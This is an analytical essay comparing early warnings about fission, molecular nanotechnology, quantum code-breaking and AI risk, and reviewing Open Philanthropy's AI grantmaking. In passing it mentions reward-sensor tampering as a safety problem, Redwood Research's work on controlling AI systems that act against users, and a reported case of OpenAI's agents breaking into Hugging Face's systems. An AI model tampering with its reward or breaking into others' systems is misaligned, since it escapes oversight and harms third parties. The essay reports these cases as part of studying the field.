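Szilard told Joliot in his February letter that a cable might follow. None came for weeks, so the French assumed he had dropped the idea of secrecy, and in mid-March they published evidence that fission releases neutrons. Fermi then thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard and his friends disagreed, because nobody had yet published how many neutrons fission releases. They got American and British physicists to promise not to publish, and on 31 March they asked Joliot to do the same.

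Joliot refused to join the pact. According to Weart, Joliot and his colleagues thought a bomb was many years away, and an American news agency had wrongly reported that a group in Washington had already published their result. As far as they knew, the pact was the work of two refugees on the fringes of Columbia. On 22 April they published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). Scientists in Britain and Germany read it and wrote to their governments, and official research began in both countries.

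Secrecy worked better a year later. Szilard withheld his own paper on how to build a reactor, and persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to withhold one that in effect described how to produce plutonium. In June 1940, with France collapsing, the physicist Gregory Breit persuaded journal editors to send him every paper on fission before printing it. The government had no part in this. Fermi had also reluctantly kept quiet about his finding that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which meant that graphite would work in a reactor.

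Weart suggests that publishing the carbon result might conceivably have changed the course of the war, because German scientists wrongly concluded that carbon was unsuitable and turned to scarce heavy water instead. *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II* (2024) casts doubt on this simple account. It finds that neither Fermi's measurement nor the German one can be taken at face value, and that the Americans also came close to ruling out graphite.

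Meanwhile Szilard had gone to the government. Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt dated 2 August 1939, and Roosevelt appointed a uranium committee. It met on 21 October under Lyman Briggs, the director of the National Bureau of Standards. Szilard wanted only official approval, so he could raise private money. When someone asked about costs, he said graphite would cost about $2,000 and further experiments might bring the total to $6,000. The army's representative, a colonel, replied that morale, not weapons, wins wars. Eugene Wigner, another Hungarian physicist, said that if so, perhaps the army's budget could be cut, and the colonel agreed to the $2,000.

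The committee eventually paid $6,000. Szilard found it incredible that from the end of June 1939 until the spring of 1940 nobody in the United States ran any experiment aimed at a chain reaction in natural uranium. Later in 1940 Briggs dissolved the committee's own group of scientific advisers. He feared that if the government spent half a million dollars and no chain reaction was possible, Congress might ask why the government had taken the advice of recent immigrants. This episode fits Cotton-Barratt's suspicion that people avoid preparing for unlikely events because they hate looking silly.

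By 1941, Wellerstein says, American officials had concluded that a bomb was probably too difficult to build during the war. A British committee code-named MAUD concluded the opposite. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* explains that the committee drew on work by two refugees, Rudolf Peierls and Otto Frisch, and found that a lump of sufficiently pure uranium-235, a rare form of uranium, could explode. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) describes how Briggs filed the committee's report away without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian in the British programme, flew to the United States to find out why nobody had replied, and started telling people about the findings himself.

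Vannevar Bush, who ran American war research, took the findings to Roosevelt on 9 October 1941. Over the next three years, the United States spent about $1.8 billion on the bomb, more than a hundred times the roughly $15 million it had spent in the previous three.

### Which early efforts changed anything

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on AI safety, asked Katja Grace to find out whether Szilard really had foreseen a dangerous technology and reduced the risk. MIRI's *New report* summarises what she found, though nobody had separately vetted the conclusions:

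- **The patent** may have been meant to keep the idea secret or to interest the military. It did neither.
- **The secrecy campaign** held back many sensitive results and encouraged others to do the same. It probably slowed the German project somewhat, but Germany was far behind for other reasons.
- **Einstein's letter** led to the uranium committee, but the committee doesn't seem to have caused the later acceleration.

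Wellerstein goes further and doubts that the date of the bomb would have changed if Einstein had never written. He expects that another part of the government, such as the navy's research laboratory, would soon have set up a similar committee. The Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project*, an official history, instead treats Roosevelt's approval in October 1939 as the first of many decisions that led to the bomb. Both accounts can be true, since somebody else might have taken that first step anyway. Wellerstein also allows that the committee may have kept some scientists working on uranium who would otherwise have moved to other war work.

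I find Grace's view of the committee convincing, mostly because the committee spent so little. It paid for a few tons of graphite and did not act on the most important report it received, so it is hard to credit it with a $2 billion project. The MAUD report succeeded because it described how to build a bomb, and because Bush and Roosevelt trusted the people who wrote it.

The secrecy campaign is harder to judge, because complete success might also have slowed Britain. The French paper helped to start the British research that led to MAUD, so if Joliot had agreed to secrecy, both the German and American projects might have come later. It is also unclear which date would have been best. Szilard wanted to prevent a German monopoly, but Germany never came close to a bomb, and he later petitioned against using the American one on Japan. He had foreseen the technology better than almost anyone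 but had little influence over what governments did with it.

### The dispute over speculative nanoethics

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler described "assemblers", machines the size of large molecules that would build products atom by atom, including copies of themselves. They would make goods extremely cheap and repair ageing cells, but there was also a fear that escaped assemblers might consume everything alive, a scenario known as grey goo. In 2000 Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, argued for giving up such research altogether. That year the US government announced a large nanotechnology programme, most of which was chemistry and materials science on a very small scale.

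Three researchers in Toronto warned in 2003 that the ethics of nanotechnology was falling behind the science. Within six years the subject had its own journal, at least ten books and more than 100 papers and reports. The German philosopher Alfred Nordmann thought much of this effort was going to the wrong subjects.

Nordmann (2007), in *If and Then*, called ethical concern "a scarce and valuable resource" that people shouldn't spend on incredible futures. He mainly criticised sentences that open with an "if", such as "if molecular manufacturing is possible within 20 to 50 years", and end with a demand, such as "then we must prepare for an age of abundance". By the end, the speaker has stopped treating the technology as hypothetical. An estimate of expected impact made this way leaves out the probability, so if the probability is 1%, the estimate is a hundred times too large.

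Nordmann contrasted this with global warming, where people first checked whether the trend was real and then looked for ways to slow it, rather than holding conferences on the ethics of life under water. Debates about molecular machines skipped that first step, and they also made the technology seem more credible, because the public could reasonably assume that philosophers wouldn't discuss the rules for something impossible.

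In *Against nanoethics*, a post on the blog Soft Machines, the physicist Richard Jones writes that Nordmann wanted a scientific academy to report on whether molecular manufacturing was possible. The US National Research Council came close to doing this in 2006, and concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict how fast or how accurately molecular assemblers could work. This didn't rule assemblers out, but it was not a sufficient basis for economic planning.

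Nordmann and Rip (2009), in *Mind the gap revisited*, put the argument explicitly in terms of opportunity cost. Supporters of early debate had said that raising an irrelevant concern does less harm than being unprepared. Nordmann and Rip answered that this leaves out what else the same people could have worked on. While ethicists discussed machines that read thoughts, few studied the electrodes that surgeons were already implanting in patients with Parkinson's disease, although these implants can alter mood and even personality. Remote monitoring, which was likely to change how patients deal with doctors and hospitals, also got little attention. The examples are good, but they don't show that the people who wrote about mind-reading would otherwise have written about electrodes.

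The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied in 2008 that speculation was not the real issue. She argued that ethicists should work on whatever is most valuable, and that an unlikely scenario can deserve attention if enough is at stake. A ban on speculation would also leave scientists without guidance on research whose results are still far off. Her argument applies the expected-impact rule to philosophy, and in principle it answers Nordmann. But the rule requires a probability, and Nordmann's complaint was that ethicists had mostly not tried to find one.

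In *Explorative nanophilosophy*, Armin Grunwald, who works on technology assessment, takes a middle position. He accepts speculation as long as people first work out which parts rest on knowledge and which on assumption. He calls the result exploration, which can clarify what people believe about human nature or the future, rather than applied ethics, which advises on what to do now. For a ministry, this would mean that a speculative technology can justify some research but not yet a law. That seems the most useful of the three positions, though it gives no guidance on how much research is justified.

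### What became of the incredible futures

No one has built an assembler. Nanotechnology has instead produced finer computer chips, sunscreens with invisible particles, and the fatty capsules that carry the active ingredient of some Covid-19 vaccines. Umbrello (2019), in *Explorative Nanophilosophy as Tecnoscienza*, divides the subject into "normal" and "speculative" nanotechnology, and observes that the field began with the speculative kind and has since moved away from it. The field's first real ethical problem was whether tiny particles are toxic, which had little to do with grey goo. On molecular machines, a ministry that followed Nordmann's advice in 2007 would have lost nothing by 2026.

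Nordmann's other examples have done less well for him. He mocked a workshop that extrapolated from the speed at which paralysed people could spell words through a brain implant, and suggested that they might communicate at about the speed of speech by 2020. In 2023 two American teams reported implants that let paralysed women communicate at 62 and 78 words a minute, between a third and a half of normal speed. The forecast was too optimistic, but not absurd. (The implants decode attempts to speak, so Nordmann's doubts about reading thoughts still stand.)

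Nordmann also objected to Bostrom's argument that people should consider the possibility of human-level AI by 2050 because nobody could be sure it wouldn't happen. Nordmann was right that uncertainty alone is a poor reason, but the median date for human-level AI in the 2023 survey of AI researchers also fell just before 2050. In 2007, a rule against "incredible" futures would have excluded both AI and assemblers, with no way to tell which exclusion was the mistake.

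### Mosca's rule

Most encryption on the internet relies on problems that ordinary computers can't solve in any reasonable time, such as finding which two prime numbers multiply to give a very large number. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could solve these problems quickly. This mainly threatens the methods two computers use to agree on a secret key or sign a message. *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (2026) explains that the ciphers that then scramble the data are much less exposed.

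Nobody needs to own a quantum computer to begin an attack. A spy can record encrypted messages today and store them until a machine exists that can read them. The cryptographer Michele Mosca therefore proposed a rule that compares three lengths of time:

- x, the years for which the data must stay secret
- y, the years it will take to move to new encryption
- z, the years until someone has a code-breaking machine

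If x + y > z, it is time to start, and strictly speaking already late. The last message sent with the old encryption goes out in year y and has to stay secret until year y + x. The latest safe time to start is therefore z − x − y years from now. Here are three made-up organisations, if the machine is 12 years away:

| Data | x | y | x + y | Latest safe start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Card payments | 3 | 4 | 7 | In 5 years |
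| Tax records | 7 | 5 | 12 | Today |
| Medical records | 30 | 8 | 38 | 26 years ago |

The hospital can't protect everything, however quickly it acts. A record that someone intercepts today would be readable from year 12, when it should have stayed secret for another 18 years. Starting now still helps, because each year of delay adds another year of records to those at risk. (Forging a signature works only once the machine exists, so for signatures x drops out of the rule.)

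Since nobody knows z, the rule works better with a probability. In a 2024 survey for the Global Risk Institute, experts gave on average a 19% to 34% chance of a code-breaking machine within ten years, depending on how one interprets the ranges they chose from. An organisation whose x and y add up to ten years therefore had roughly that chance of exposure even if it started at once.

The rule also leaves out money. In 2024 the White House estimated that the US government would spend about $7.1 billion over a decade on moving to post-quantum cryptography, not counting national security systems. Suppose there were a 25% chance that a quantum computer able to break current encryption would arrive in that time, and the work were useless otherwise. The spending would then break even if it prevented about $28 billion in losses when the machine arrived. The real threshold is lower, because a machine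 that arrived later would still force agencies to switch, so starting early mostly brings the expense forward.

### Standards and shrinking estimates

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked cryptographers for replacements in 2016 and published its first three standards in August 2024, one for agreeing on keys and two for signatures. It has since chosen a second method for keys, in case the first fails. Waiting for this competition was worthwhile, because in 2022 two researchers broke one of the remaining candidates in about an hour on an ordinary computer. Anyone who had adopted it early would have been less safe than before.

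NIST's draft plan of November 2024 would discourage the common encryption method RSA-2048 after 2030 and forbid it after 2035. British guidance from March 2025 asks organisations to plan by 2028, make the most important changes by 2031 and finish by 2035. For ordinary web browsing, a few companies have already done most of the work, and most of the people whose traffic has changed have never thought about it. In October 2025 Cloudflare, which handles a large share of web traffic, reported that more than half of the human traffic it carried used the new key agreement.

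Since the deadlines were first drafted, estimates of the machine needed to break RSA-2048 or its main alternative, elliptic-curve encryption, have fallen sharply:

| Date of estimate | Target | Qubits | Time to break one key |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | RSA-2048 | 20 million | 8 hours |
| March 2026 | Elliptic curve | Under 500,000 | Minutes |
| March 2026 | RSA-2048 | 10,000 | 100 years |
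| October 2026 | RSA-2048 | 23,000 | 3.14 days |
| November 2026 | RSA-2048 | 1 million | 2.66 days |

The figures assume different hardware, so they don't form a single trend. *4,099 Qubits* warns that, of the best-known reductions for RSA-2048, only the drop from 20 million qubits in 2019 to under a million in May 2025 is a like-for-like comparison. The November figure, from *Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues* (2026), uses the same hardware model as the May 2025 estimate. Even across these comparable estimates, part of the reduction comes from running the machine for longer. Between 2019 and November 2026, the number of qubits fell twentyfold but the running time rose eightfold, so the total work in qubit-hours fell only by a factor of about two and a half.

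The most striking estimate, 10,000 qubits, is also the least alarming. QuTech's *What do new quantum resource estimates mean for encryption* (2026) explains that these qubits would be single atoms, which run about a thousand times more slowly than chips. A machine of that size would need almost three years to break one elliptic-curve key and a century to break one RSA-2048 key. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026) reaches its estimate of 23,000 by using "cat" qubits, which are designed to make one of the two main kinds of error extremely rare, and by assuming that this error never happens.

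The elliptic-curve result from Google worries me more. The Quantum Insider's *Q-Day Just Got Closer* (2026) puts the previous best estimate at roughly 9 million qubits, so the estimate has fallen by about 95% in three years. An attack that takes minutes could also interfere with a payment in progress.

Whether such news matters depends on who reads it. If the machine turned out to be 8 years away instead of 12, the card company could wait only one year instead of five, and the tax office would already be four years late. The hospital should start at once if z is below 38, so no plausible estimate would change its decision. Its staff would do better to find out where they still use old encryption than to follow the news.

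### How the three compare

| | Fission | Molecular assemblers | Code-breaking quantum computers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probability given at the time | 10% for a chain reaction (1939) | No agreed figure | 19–34% within ten years (2024) |
| Lead time | 6.5 years from discovery to bomb | 40 years since Drexler's book, and not built | 32 years since Shor's result, and not built |
| Cost of watching | Very low until 1940, then very high | Low | Low while researchers publish |
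| Leverage of early actors | Some, but it needed nearly everyone's agreement | Hardly any | High |

The probabilities look similar for fission and quantum computing, but they supported very different plans. Szilard's secrecy needed the cooperation of almost every nuclear physicist outside the dictatorships, and one refusal in Paris was enough to undo it. A bank that replaces its encryption needs its customers' software to support the new kind, but it knows what to install and doesn't need a promise from anyone building a quantum computer. In 1934, even a minister who fully believed Szilard's patent couldn't have done much more than pay for experiments, and Szilard would have started with the wrong elements.

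Expected impact was a reasonable guide to which of these technologies to watch, but a poor guide to how much anyone could achieve by working on them. Ranking the three by expected impact would have put fission first, correctly in hindsight, but someone with a year to spare in 1934 could probably have done little good. A cryptographer who started on new encryption in the 1990s worked on a smaller danger but had a better chance of reducing it.

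In all three cases, following the technology took little effort as long as researchers published. A physicist who read two or three journals could follow fission almost perfectly until mid-1940. Western papers on fission then stopped appearing, but their absence was also informative. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed it and wrote to Stalin that the Americans must be working on a bomb. Quantum researchers still publish their estimates, but a government that built a code-breaking machine would have strong reasons to hide it. Anyone who waits for the first machine to be announced before changing their encryption will act too late, because the announcement may be withheld and because messages already recorded could be decrypted.

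### What the cases can't show

Szilard looks better in hindsight than he did in 1934. Wellerstein says the patent seems visionary only if one filters out the wrong and confused parts, and that popular histories do this because it makes a better story. Hindsight has the opposite effect on Drexler, whose ideas look foolish partly because nobody has built an assembler yet. If Fermi's estimate of ten per cent was a sound judgement on what he knew in January 1939, the discovery of the neutrons that March did not make it wrong.

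Three cases are also far too few to show how often early warnings come true. One of these technologies has arrived, but even in a random sample of all past warnings, one arrival in three would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 91%. This sample isn't random. People remember fission because it led to the bomb and grey goo because it was vivid. They have mostly forgotten the dull warnings that came to nothing, and a sample of warnings leaves out technologies that caused harm without any warning.

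Claims about what early actors changed rest on guesses about what would have happened without them. Ord hoped that a rough comparison of the five powers that tried to build a bomb during the same war would give some help. But he also lists reasons why newer technologies may go differently. The fission projects were secret government programmes to build a weapon on the brink of total war, whereas companies are developing AI to sell, mostly in peacetime. He recommends using the history as a source of dangers and strategies that people might not have thought of.

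A better test would start from warnings instead of outcomes. Someone could list every technology that a few serious scientists called potentially world-changing in, say, 1980, record what those scientists recommended, and then find out what happened to each technology, including the ones now forgotten.

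## The early philanthropic bet on AI

In 2016, more than six years before the release of ChatGPT, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving) made risks from advanced AI a major priority. At the time, computers could beat the best human players at Go but couldn't hold a sensible conversation.

### The case for AI in 2016

Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, was fairly confident that the most thorough investigation possible would put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more, and highly confident that it would put it at 1% or more. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he argued that the stakes more than made up for a probability that low.

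The biggest US policy changes that Open Philanthropy had considered might be worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Suppose one is worth $300 billion a year, and transformative AI would double annual world output, which was then about $75 trillion. The effect of AI would be 250 times as large. Weighted by a 10% probability, it would still be 25 times as large, and at 1% it would be 2.5 times as large. But this rough calculation leaves out how much of either effect a funder could change.

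Karnofsky expected AI to do more good than harm. He worried mainly about misuse and catastrophic accidents, though he thought such accidents fairly unlikely overall. He gave job losses lower priority because they would probably come gradually, do less extreme damage and attract more attention from others. Hardly anyone was working on the catastrophic risks. According to GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute each had a budget of about $1 million a year.

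Karnofsky based the 10% mainly on long discussions with three technical advisers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, all of them friends. With three other early-career researchers, the advisers listed the kinds of reasoning that AI couldn't yet reproduce and discussed how people might solve each one. Nothing on the list clearly required decades of trial and error, and the group's combined judgement was that the chance was at least 10%. Karnofsky gave less weight to surveys. The best one available implied a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2024 (the median answer) or 2034 (the mean), but he suspected that most respondents had answered off the cuff.

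Karnofsky admitted that this might be an "echo chamber". As a check, his team asked 35 other AI researchers to talk, making a particular effort to find sceptics, and had spoken with 25 by the time he wrote. Most seemed broadly supportive, but most had also spent little time on the question, and a few prominent people who might have been very sceptical declined to talk. The conversations were decent evidence that the plan wasn't absurd, but weak evidence for the 10% estimate.

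He also considered the overoptimistic AI forecasts made before the mid-1970s and thought there was a substantial chance that his own organisation would have believed them. He found later forecasts fairly cautious, so he discounted researchers' enthusiasm without dismissing it.

Karnofsky had previously argued against acting on tiny probabilities of vast payoffs, so he had to explain why this case was different. He answered that the investigation could have produced a lower number, for example if the list of unsolved problems had been longer and more varied. He gave a chance of 5% or less to two other developments that might have looked about as likely to an outsider: lab-grown meat that competes with ordinary meat within 20 years, and a single drug that works extremely well against many kinds of cancer. An estimate that could have come out lower is better evidence than a refusal to rule something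 out, though it can still be wrong.

Karnofsky compared AI with possible catastrophes and with other developments that might transform the world, including better control of human biology, very cheap clean energy and atomically precise manufacturing. Of these, he thought only pandemics were clearly much more likely than transformative AI within 20 years, and Open Philanthropy already worked on those. AI had made striking recent progress, it might need only a few more breakthroughs, and nobody could name a definite obstacle. It could also speed up most of the other technologies. But he hadn't investigated many of the alternatives to his satisfaction, so he was comparing AI, which he had worked on for a year, with alternatives he knew mostly from informal impressions.

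### Staff time before money

Open Philanthropy mainly committed senior staff time to AI, and that time was scarcer than its money. Karnofsky usually preferred causes where good grants were ready to make and took little staff time. AI had few such grants, so the opportunity cost of choosing it was what the same staff could have found by investigating other causes. He planned a formal review after about a year. Dewey, the officer in charge of the programme, reported in his talk *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* (2017) that AI was still taking up a lot of senior staff time.

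This makes the original decision easier to defend than a decision to spend $1 billion would have been. An organisation can spend a year of staff time investigating, then stop if what it learns is discouraging.

The decision also depended on trusting a few people's judgement. In *Evolution of my views on potential risks of advanced artificial intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) wrote that Open Philanthropy deliberately gave great weight to the views of individual leaders and programme officers. In a longer account, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, he described changing his views on AI, on the effective altruism community, and on how much a promising idea needs metrics and feedback. A funder that insisted on measurable results would probably never have chosen AI in 2016. But outsiders couldn't check the reasoning, and Karnofsky conceded that his public case for the 10% wouldn't convince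 everyone.

### Reservations at the time

Karnofsky's biggest doubt was about tractability. Transformative AI might be more than a century away, and by then researchers might have abandoned the methods that people were trying to make safe. He became more hopeful because those methods were more likely to matter if AI came within 20 years, and because his advisers had found problems that people could work on straight away. For example, a system that learns by seeking rewards might tamper with the sensor that records them instead of doing its job. He also wanted to train people who could work on whatever problems turned out to be important.

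His doubts were reasonable for the early years. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, Karnofsky listed 39 projects he was excited about, many of them with clear goals. The accompanying text describes earlier safety work as frustrating, with little feedback. Early funding may therefore have done more by preparing people for this later work than through the research it paid for.

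Another worry was that publicity could do harm, because exaggerated media stories might lead to premature regulation and turn AI researchers against the subject. Karnofsky thought that regulating the AI of 2016 would probably be unhelpful or worse, since it did a lot of good and posed few risks. By 2025 he saw no way to make the risk low without government policy. These views are compatible, because AI systems had changed so much, but the second is a reason to ask whether fear of early regulation delayed useful work on policy.

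He also thought that AI companies might do all the necessary safety work themselves, which would make the grants redundant, or that preventing catastrophic accidents might be fairly easy.

### Ten years of grants

| Period | Committed to AI | Share of all giving |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2016–2023 | About $330 million in total | Not available |
| 2024 | $168 million | About a quarter |
| 2025 | $351 million | About a third |
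| 2026 | Over $1 billion expected | Not available |

The first figure comes from Campos and Schiff's *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, and the later ones come from Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. The later figures cover technical safety, security and building up the field, so they may leave out some policy grants. The shares are estimates based on Berger's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), which reports that total giving grew by over 50% in 2025, to more than $1 billion.

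If Coefficient Giving reaches $1 billion for AI in 2026, it will have committed more in that year than in the previous ten combined. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in the whole of 2025.

A higher probability of transformative AI explains only a small part of this growth. The expert panel's 35% chance by 2040 is 3.5 times Karnofsky's minimum of 10% by 2036, but $1 billion is about 24 times average yearly spending from 2016 to 2023. Another reason is that there is now much more to fund. Coefficient Giving also says that AI may arrive within a few years, and that organisations that expand now will be able to use the money it expects from new donors. Hiring takes time, so a dollar today is worth more to these organisations than a dollar in two years.

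According to Campos and Schiff, the earlier money paid to train young researchers, funded conferences, fellowships and academic research, and helped to keep existing institutes running and start new ones. Grants have since grown much larger. In 2026, Coefficient Giving approved $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation for research on keeping AI systems in line with human intentions. It also recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that might be working against their users.

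Redwood's work is one of the clearer results of early philanthropic funding. When OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI brought in Redwood as one of two outside groups to investigate. A company can commission an independent investigation only if people outside the industry have the skills, which take years to acquire.

Coefficient Giving now makes grants much faster than it did in 2016, when Karnofsky wanted plenty of advice and reflection before any major grant. A typical grant in 2026 needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman got $10 million towards an institute 12 days after the first conversation. The speed makes sense if AI may arrive soon, but it leaves less time to notice that a grant could do harm. Staff time is the main limit on what Coefficient Giving can do,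 as it was ten years ago.

### Help for AI companies

In 2017 Open Philanthropy granted $30 million to OpenAI, then a nonprofit, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. Critics say the grant helped OpenAI succeed and so sped up the development of dangerous AI. Campos and Schiff report the usual reply that OpenAI would otherwise have raised the money elsewhere or a little earlier, and that the grant gave Open Philanthropy some say over safety.

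The reply is convincing about the money, since OpenAI's founding donors had already pledged $1 billion, but less so about influence. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and Open Philanthropy's main donor, later fell out with OpenAI's leaders as the organisation became more commercial. Amodei, one of the three advisers behind the 10% estimate, left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic.

Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic. *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Matrice Jacobine, 2026) reproduces part of a *New York Times* article in which he says that he and his wife, Cari Tuna, invested "to promote safety, not racing". He now thinks that Anthropic and its competitors should slow down. Some safety researchers are more harshly critical of Anthropic. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Steven Adler, formerly of OpenAI, who says many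 researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company has tried to make AI companies compete on safety.

Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in 2025, says that most of the company's competitors don't want to slow down and would be delighted if it left the race. He expects that AI progress would slow only slightly if everyone who shares his concerns avoided AI companies. He also argues that a leading company can develop cheap safety measures for others to copy and find out what the most advanced models can do.

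This is a better argument for keeping Anthropic open today than for having started it. By the time Karnofsky spoke, several companies were racing, and critics say that Anthropic helped speed up the race. Whether the safety benefits outweigh that depends on how much Anthropic sped it up and how many of its safety measures other companies would have adopted anyway, and nobody has measured either. Karnofsky is also married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, Dario's sister, which gives him a large financial stake in the company's success. His argument may still be right, but his stake is a good reason to want the same judgement from somebody without one.

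### Dependence on a few donors

A second criticism is that one organisation has had too much influence over the field. Coefficient Giving's $351 million in 2025 was almost six times the roughly $60 million that *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* reports for Longview, another funder. Most of Coefficient Giving's money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna. If Coefficient Giving's staff misjudge which research is useful, many researchers will work on the wrong things. Campos and Schiff cite a related complaint that AI safety is a "near-monoculture", in which people share a background and a way of thinking.

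Part of the reply is that Open Philanthropy entered a field with few other large funders, so it was bound to dominate at first. It has also looked for more donors. The *2025 Letter from the CEO* says money from donors other than Good Ventures more than doubled in 2025, to over $200 million, which is still only about a fifth of the total.

More donors may soon arrive, but many will have made their money from AI. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, expects the stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI to create the world's largest charitable organisations. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports an estimate by Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, that AI wealth could add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. Stan objects that independent scrutiny of AI companies would then depend on their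 share prices. If those prices collapsed, the companies and the groups that check them could run short of money at the same time. A commenter on *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026) put the chance of a fall of perhaps 80% within two years at 10% or higher. Another suggested that safety funding might matter much less after such a crash, which is plausible if AI progress stalls too.

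Coefficient Giving, which sometimes invests in for-profit companies that do safety work, has tried to remove its conflict of interest. According to the Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026), it will now give any shares it receives from these investments to the foundation, which pays for mosquito nets. Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake to a nonprofit in early 2025, so they won't profit personally from selling it. These steps weaken the financial motive to be lenient with AI companies, but they don't apply to donors who work at those companies and still own shares.

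### 80,000 Hours and the other causes

In 2025, 80,000 Hours decided to focus on helping people make the arrival of AGI go well. It thought AGI could plausibly arrive by 2030 and that most of the best careers for doing good now involved AI. It kept its material on other problems online but planned to put most of its new effort into AI.

Some people go further and say that if AGI is only a few years away, work on global health or animal welfare is nearly worthless. They argue that safe and very capable AI would solve those problems better than people can, while a catastrophe would make the work irrelevant. Even if neither happened, they say, AI might change the world so much that today's plans become useless.

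This is wrong for work that produces results quickly. A mosquito net lasts about three years. If there were a 20% chance each year that AI would arrive and make nets unnecessary, a net bought today would still give, on average, about 73% of the protection it would give without AI. With Ord's lower estimate, a 20% chance over five years, the figure is about 94%. A child whom the net saves would also live to enjoy whatever benefits AI brings. A research programme that needs fifteen years to produce a vaccine is much more likely to be made unnecessary before it helps anyone.

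AI also won't necessarily solve a problem just because it can invent a solution. It might find a cheap way to grow meat without animals, but companies would still have to build the factories, and many people might not want to eat it. Meat producers can use AI too, perhaps to make factory farming cheaper and much larger. In that case, animal protection laws passed now could become more valuable. The same applies to some work against pandemics. If AI makes it easy to learn how to build a biological weapon, controls on the ingredients matter more than when few people knew how.

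The strongest reply is that even if work on other causes keeps its full value, it can still do less good than work on AI. Suppose $1,000 does 10 units of good through nets and 50 through AI safety. A donor who cares only about the total should choose AI safety even if AGI doesn't reduce the value of the nets. Showing that nets are still worthwhile doesn't answer this, because the disagreement is about how much good the AI safety donation does. That estimate is much less certain than the one for nets, and the good done per dollar will fall as AI safety receives more money, unless the new money also leads to better projects.

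The 80,000 Hours decision is easier to defend than the claim that other work is worthless. Its staff can't keep up with every field, and AI changes so fast that advice from people who follow it part-time soon becomes outdated. But people who want to work on malaria now have one fewer place to get up-to-date advice, and the decision could turn out badly if AGI takes decades.

Funders haven't generally abandoned the other causes. Coefficient Giving says it is also significantly increasing its giving to global health and farm animal welfare in 2026, and it made its largest-ever grant to the Against Malaria Foundation that August. Fore (2026), in *AI workers just got together and donated $40 million*, reports that the money went towards improving the lives of farm animals. So some donors who work on AI still think other causes are worth large sums.

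### Forecast, decision and result

Karnofsky's forecast looks good so far, and may have been too cautious. It can't be settled until 2036, and even then the arrival of transformative AI would be stronger evidence about the forecast than its absence. Suppose one forecaster had given transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving by then and another had given it 1%. If it arrives, the first forecaster will have thought the outcome ten times as likely as the second did. If it doesn't, there will be little to choose between them, because they gave that outcome probabilities of 90% and 99%.

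The decision can be judged now, because its quality depends on what Open Philanthropy knew in 2016. It seems to have been a good one. The stakes were high, few people were working on the problem, and the main commitment was staff time, which the organisation could cut short. A stall in AI progress in 2018 would have reduced what the money achieved without making the decision any worse. Its weakest points were that Open Philanthropy relied on a small group of friends and did not study the alternatives as carefully.

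The result is much harder to judge. Environmental groups can measure carbon emissions or water quality, but Campos and Schiff point out that funders of work on AI risk have no comparable measure. If a catastrophe never happens, people won't know whether the grants helped to prevent it. It is even unclear whether the overall effect was good or bad, since the same network of people trained safety researchers and helped to start two of the leading AI companies. In 2025, nine years after the decision, Karnofsky rated humanity's handling of AI close to 0 out of 10, and put the chance of a good outcome at about 50% if people remained reckless.

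Open Philanthropy also called its approach "hits-based giving", meaning that it expected many of its bets to fail and a few to succeed enough to make up for the rest. AI is now the most famous of those bets, so it is unrepresentative. A fair test of the approach would also include the causes it funded that failed and the ones it turned down in 2016.

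## Whether concern about AI displaces other concerns

In its first year of work on AI, Open Philanthropy used senior staff time that could have gone into investigating other causes. Some critics think whole societies make the same trade-off without noticing. They say that discussing what AI might do in twenty years leads people to neglect the harm it does now, or problems such as climate change that have little to do with AI.

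The complaint became common in 2023, after leading AI scientists and executives signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Big bang, low bar* quotes an editorial in *Nature* that urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argued that concern about extinction could displace other concerns because governments can pass only so many laws a year and academics can study only so many risks. Public debate also tends to settle on a few subjects, because people take cues from each other about what deserves attention. They concluded that making extinction a global priority would take attention from privacy, biased decisions and AI's effects on workers, and also from climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, though they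 were happy for some research on existential risk to continue. Nordmann had earlier made much the same argument about the ethics of nanotechnology, calling ethical concern a scarce resource.

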